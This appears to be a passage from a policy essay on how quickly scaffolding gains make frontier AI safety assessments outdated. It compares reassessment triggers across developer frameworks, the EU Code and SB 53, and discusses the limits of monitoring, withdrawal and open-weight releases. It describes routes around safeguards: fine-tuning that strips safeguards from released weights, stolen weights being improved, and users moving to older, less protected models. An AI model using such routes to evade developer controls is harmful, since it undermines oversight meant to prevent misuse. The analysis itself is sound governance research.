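How long a Google DeepMind assessment stays valid depends on what "performance" means in the company's rule for reassessing models. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the framework's previous version, quotes the rule that the company assesses a model at its first external deployment and when it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gemini-2.5-Pro scored much higher on MLE-bench in December 2025 than in October, but the phrase more naturally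 describes a new version of the model than a higher score from the same version. The company's 2025 framework did call for appropriate scaffolding in its tests, so that the tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build.

The EU Code has the broadest trigger. As OpenAI applies it, the company must update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. A large enough gain from an outside scaffold would qualify, but OpenAI's own examples are further training, riskier use or integration into its systems, and serious incidents. The company also records in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. It could include a specific gain from outside scaffolds among them, which would make the duty to update testable.

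OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, but it doesn't have to update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception could exclude models whose scores rise because of a new scaffold, since a developer could argue that a model's capabilities haven't changed if its weights haven't. Defining a model's capabilities as whatever people can get it to do fits better with OpenAI's view of elicitation as a lower bound.

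SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A scaffold built by outsiders does not modify the deployed model, so it does not trigger a new report. The law can still matter indirectly, because a developer whose framework promises a response to gains made by outsiders must follow through. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on company frameworks. Their effect on this problem therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to put in their frameworks.

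Teams that build scaffolds probably have no duties under these laws in most cases. The laws define a frontier model by how much compute was used to train it, and writing a scaffold involves no training. A start-up could therefore double a model's score with a new scaffold and not have to report it.

### Is a medal rate evidence of danger?

A critic could accept all of this but object that a Kaggle medal rate doesn't measure a dangerous capability. None of these frameworks defines a threshold by medal count, and an agent could use Kaggle-specific methods to win many more medals without becoming much more useful to OpenAI's researchers.

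This is a good reason not to assume that any real assessment stays valid for 2.6 months, but it doesn't show that real assessments last longer. The thresholds that matter are often too vague for anyone to measure how close a model is to them. A forum critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "a superhuman research-scientist agent" without naming a benchmark or a method. The alternative criterion, a fivefold speedup in progress over several months, might already be within the error of current measurements, according to the critique.

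Developers use proxies in practice. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests, and its safety group can conclude that a model is below High when the results stay under them. Those thresholds are numbers, so OpenAI could calculate a margin and a growth rate for each test. Scores on these tests could grow faster or slower than on MLE-bench. Hacking into a system, like competing on Kaggle, takes many attempts with clear feedback, so a good scaffold might help just as much.

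### Do newer models make old assessments irrelevant?

New models now replace old ones every few months, and a new model often does better in a simple scaffold than its predecessor did in an elaborate one. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post, doubted that better commercial scaffolds could raise SWE-bench scores by more than the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. If that is typical, how long the old model's assessment stays valid hardly matters, because anyone who wants the most capable agent will use the new model. OpenAI's exception for a model it is about to replace reflects the same reasoning.

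This is often true, but the exceptions can be large. More than a month after Gemini-3-Pro-Preview came out, Baidu's agent with the older Gemini-2.5-Pro beat every published result with the newer model, and it held that lead for nine days. The new model also has its own assessment, which outside teams can test immediately with the scaffolds they built for the old one.

Safeguards complicate the argument further. OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High in cybersecurity and the GPT-5.6 models High, which brings stricter protections against misuse. Someone blocked by those protections might prefer an older, less protected model with a better scaffold, if it is still available. The older model's usefulness to that person should be compared with having no model.

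### Monitoring, withdrawal and open weights

After release, a developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, block some requests, limit access to trusted users or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes blocking safeguards and monitoring as part of its defences, and Anthropic's 2025 policy included replacing a deployed model with a weaker one as a last resort. An assessment that stays valid only briefly is more acceptable if the developer can act when it expires.

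Monitoring works best when dangerous use looks different from ordinary use. Requests for help with a pathogen may stand out, but an agent that speeds up AI research sends the same kind of requests as one that predicts taxi fares. Withdrawing a model depends on the developer learning that its score has risen, and a team with a private agent has no reason to announce the rise. Neither measure helps if someone steals the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore left a safety margin in case someone stole a model and improved it in the months after testing.

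A developer gives up these options when it releases a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy of DeepSeek-R1, run it on private machines and combine it with any scaffold that appears later. They can also train it further, as Du and colleagues did with a small Qwen model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that better scaffolding or training could radically change what an open model can do, so a developer would struggle to specify in advance the most dangerous user its tests have to represent.

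OpenAI's framework counts the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and it says testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will be public. Anthropic's 2025 policy warned that once weights are public, it may be impossible to show that a model's safeguards resist misuse, because fine-tuning removes the safeguards so easily.

A later test of an open model can still warn governments and inform the developer's next release, but it can't undo the original release. The safety margin therefore has to cover all future growth, not just the growth before the next test. In the invented case, two years at o1-preview's rate would add 18 points, slightly more than the 16.4 available. Two years at DeepSeek-R1's rate would add 60 points, so only a model that won no medals could pass. Growth would slow long before then, but nobody knows at what score, and the developer has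 to make the release decision before finding out.
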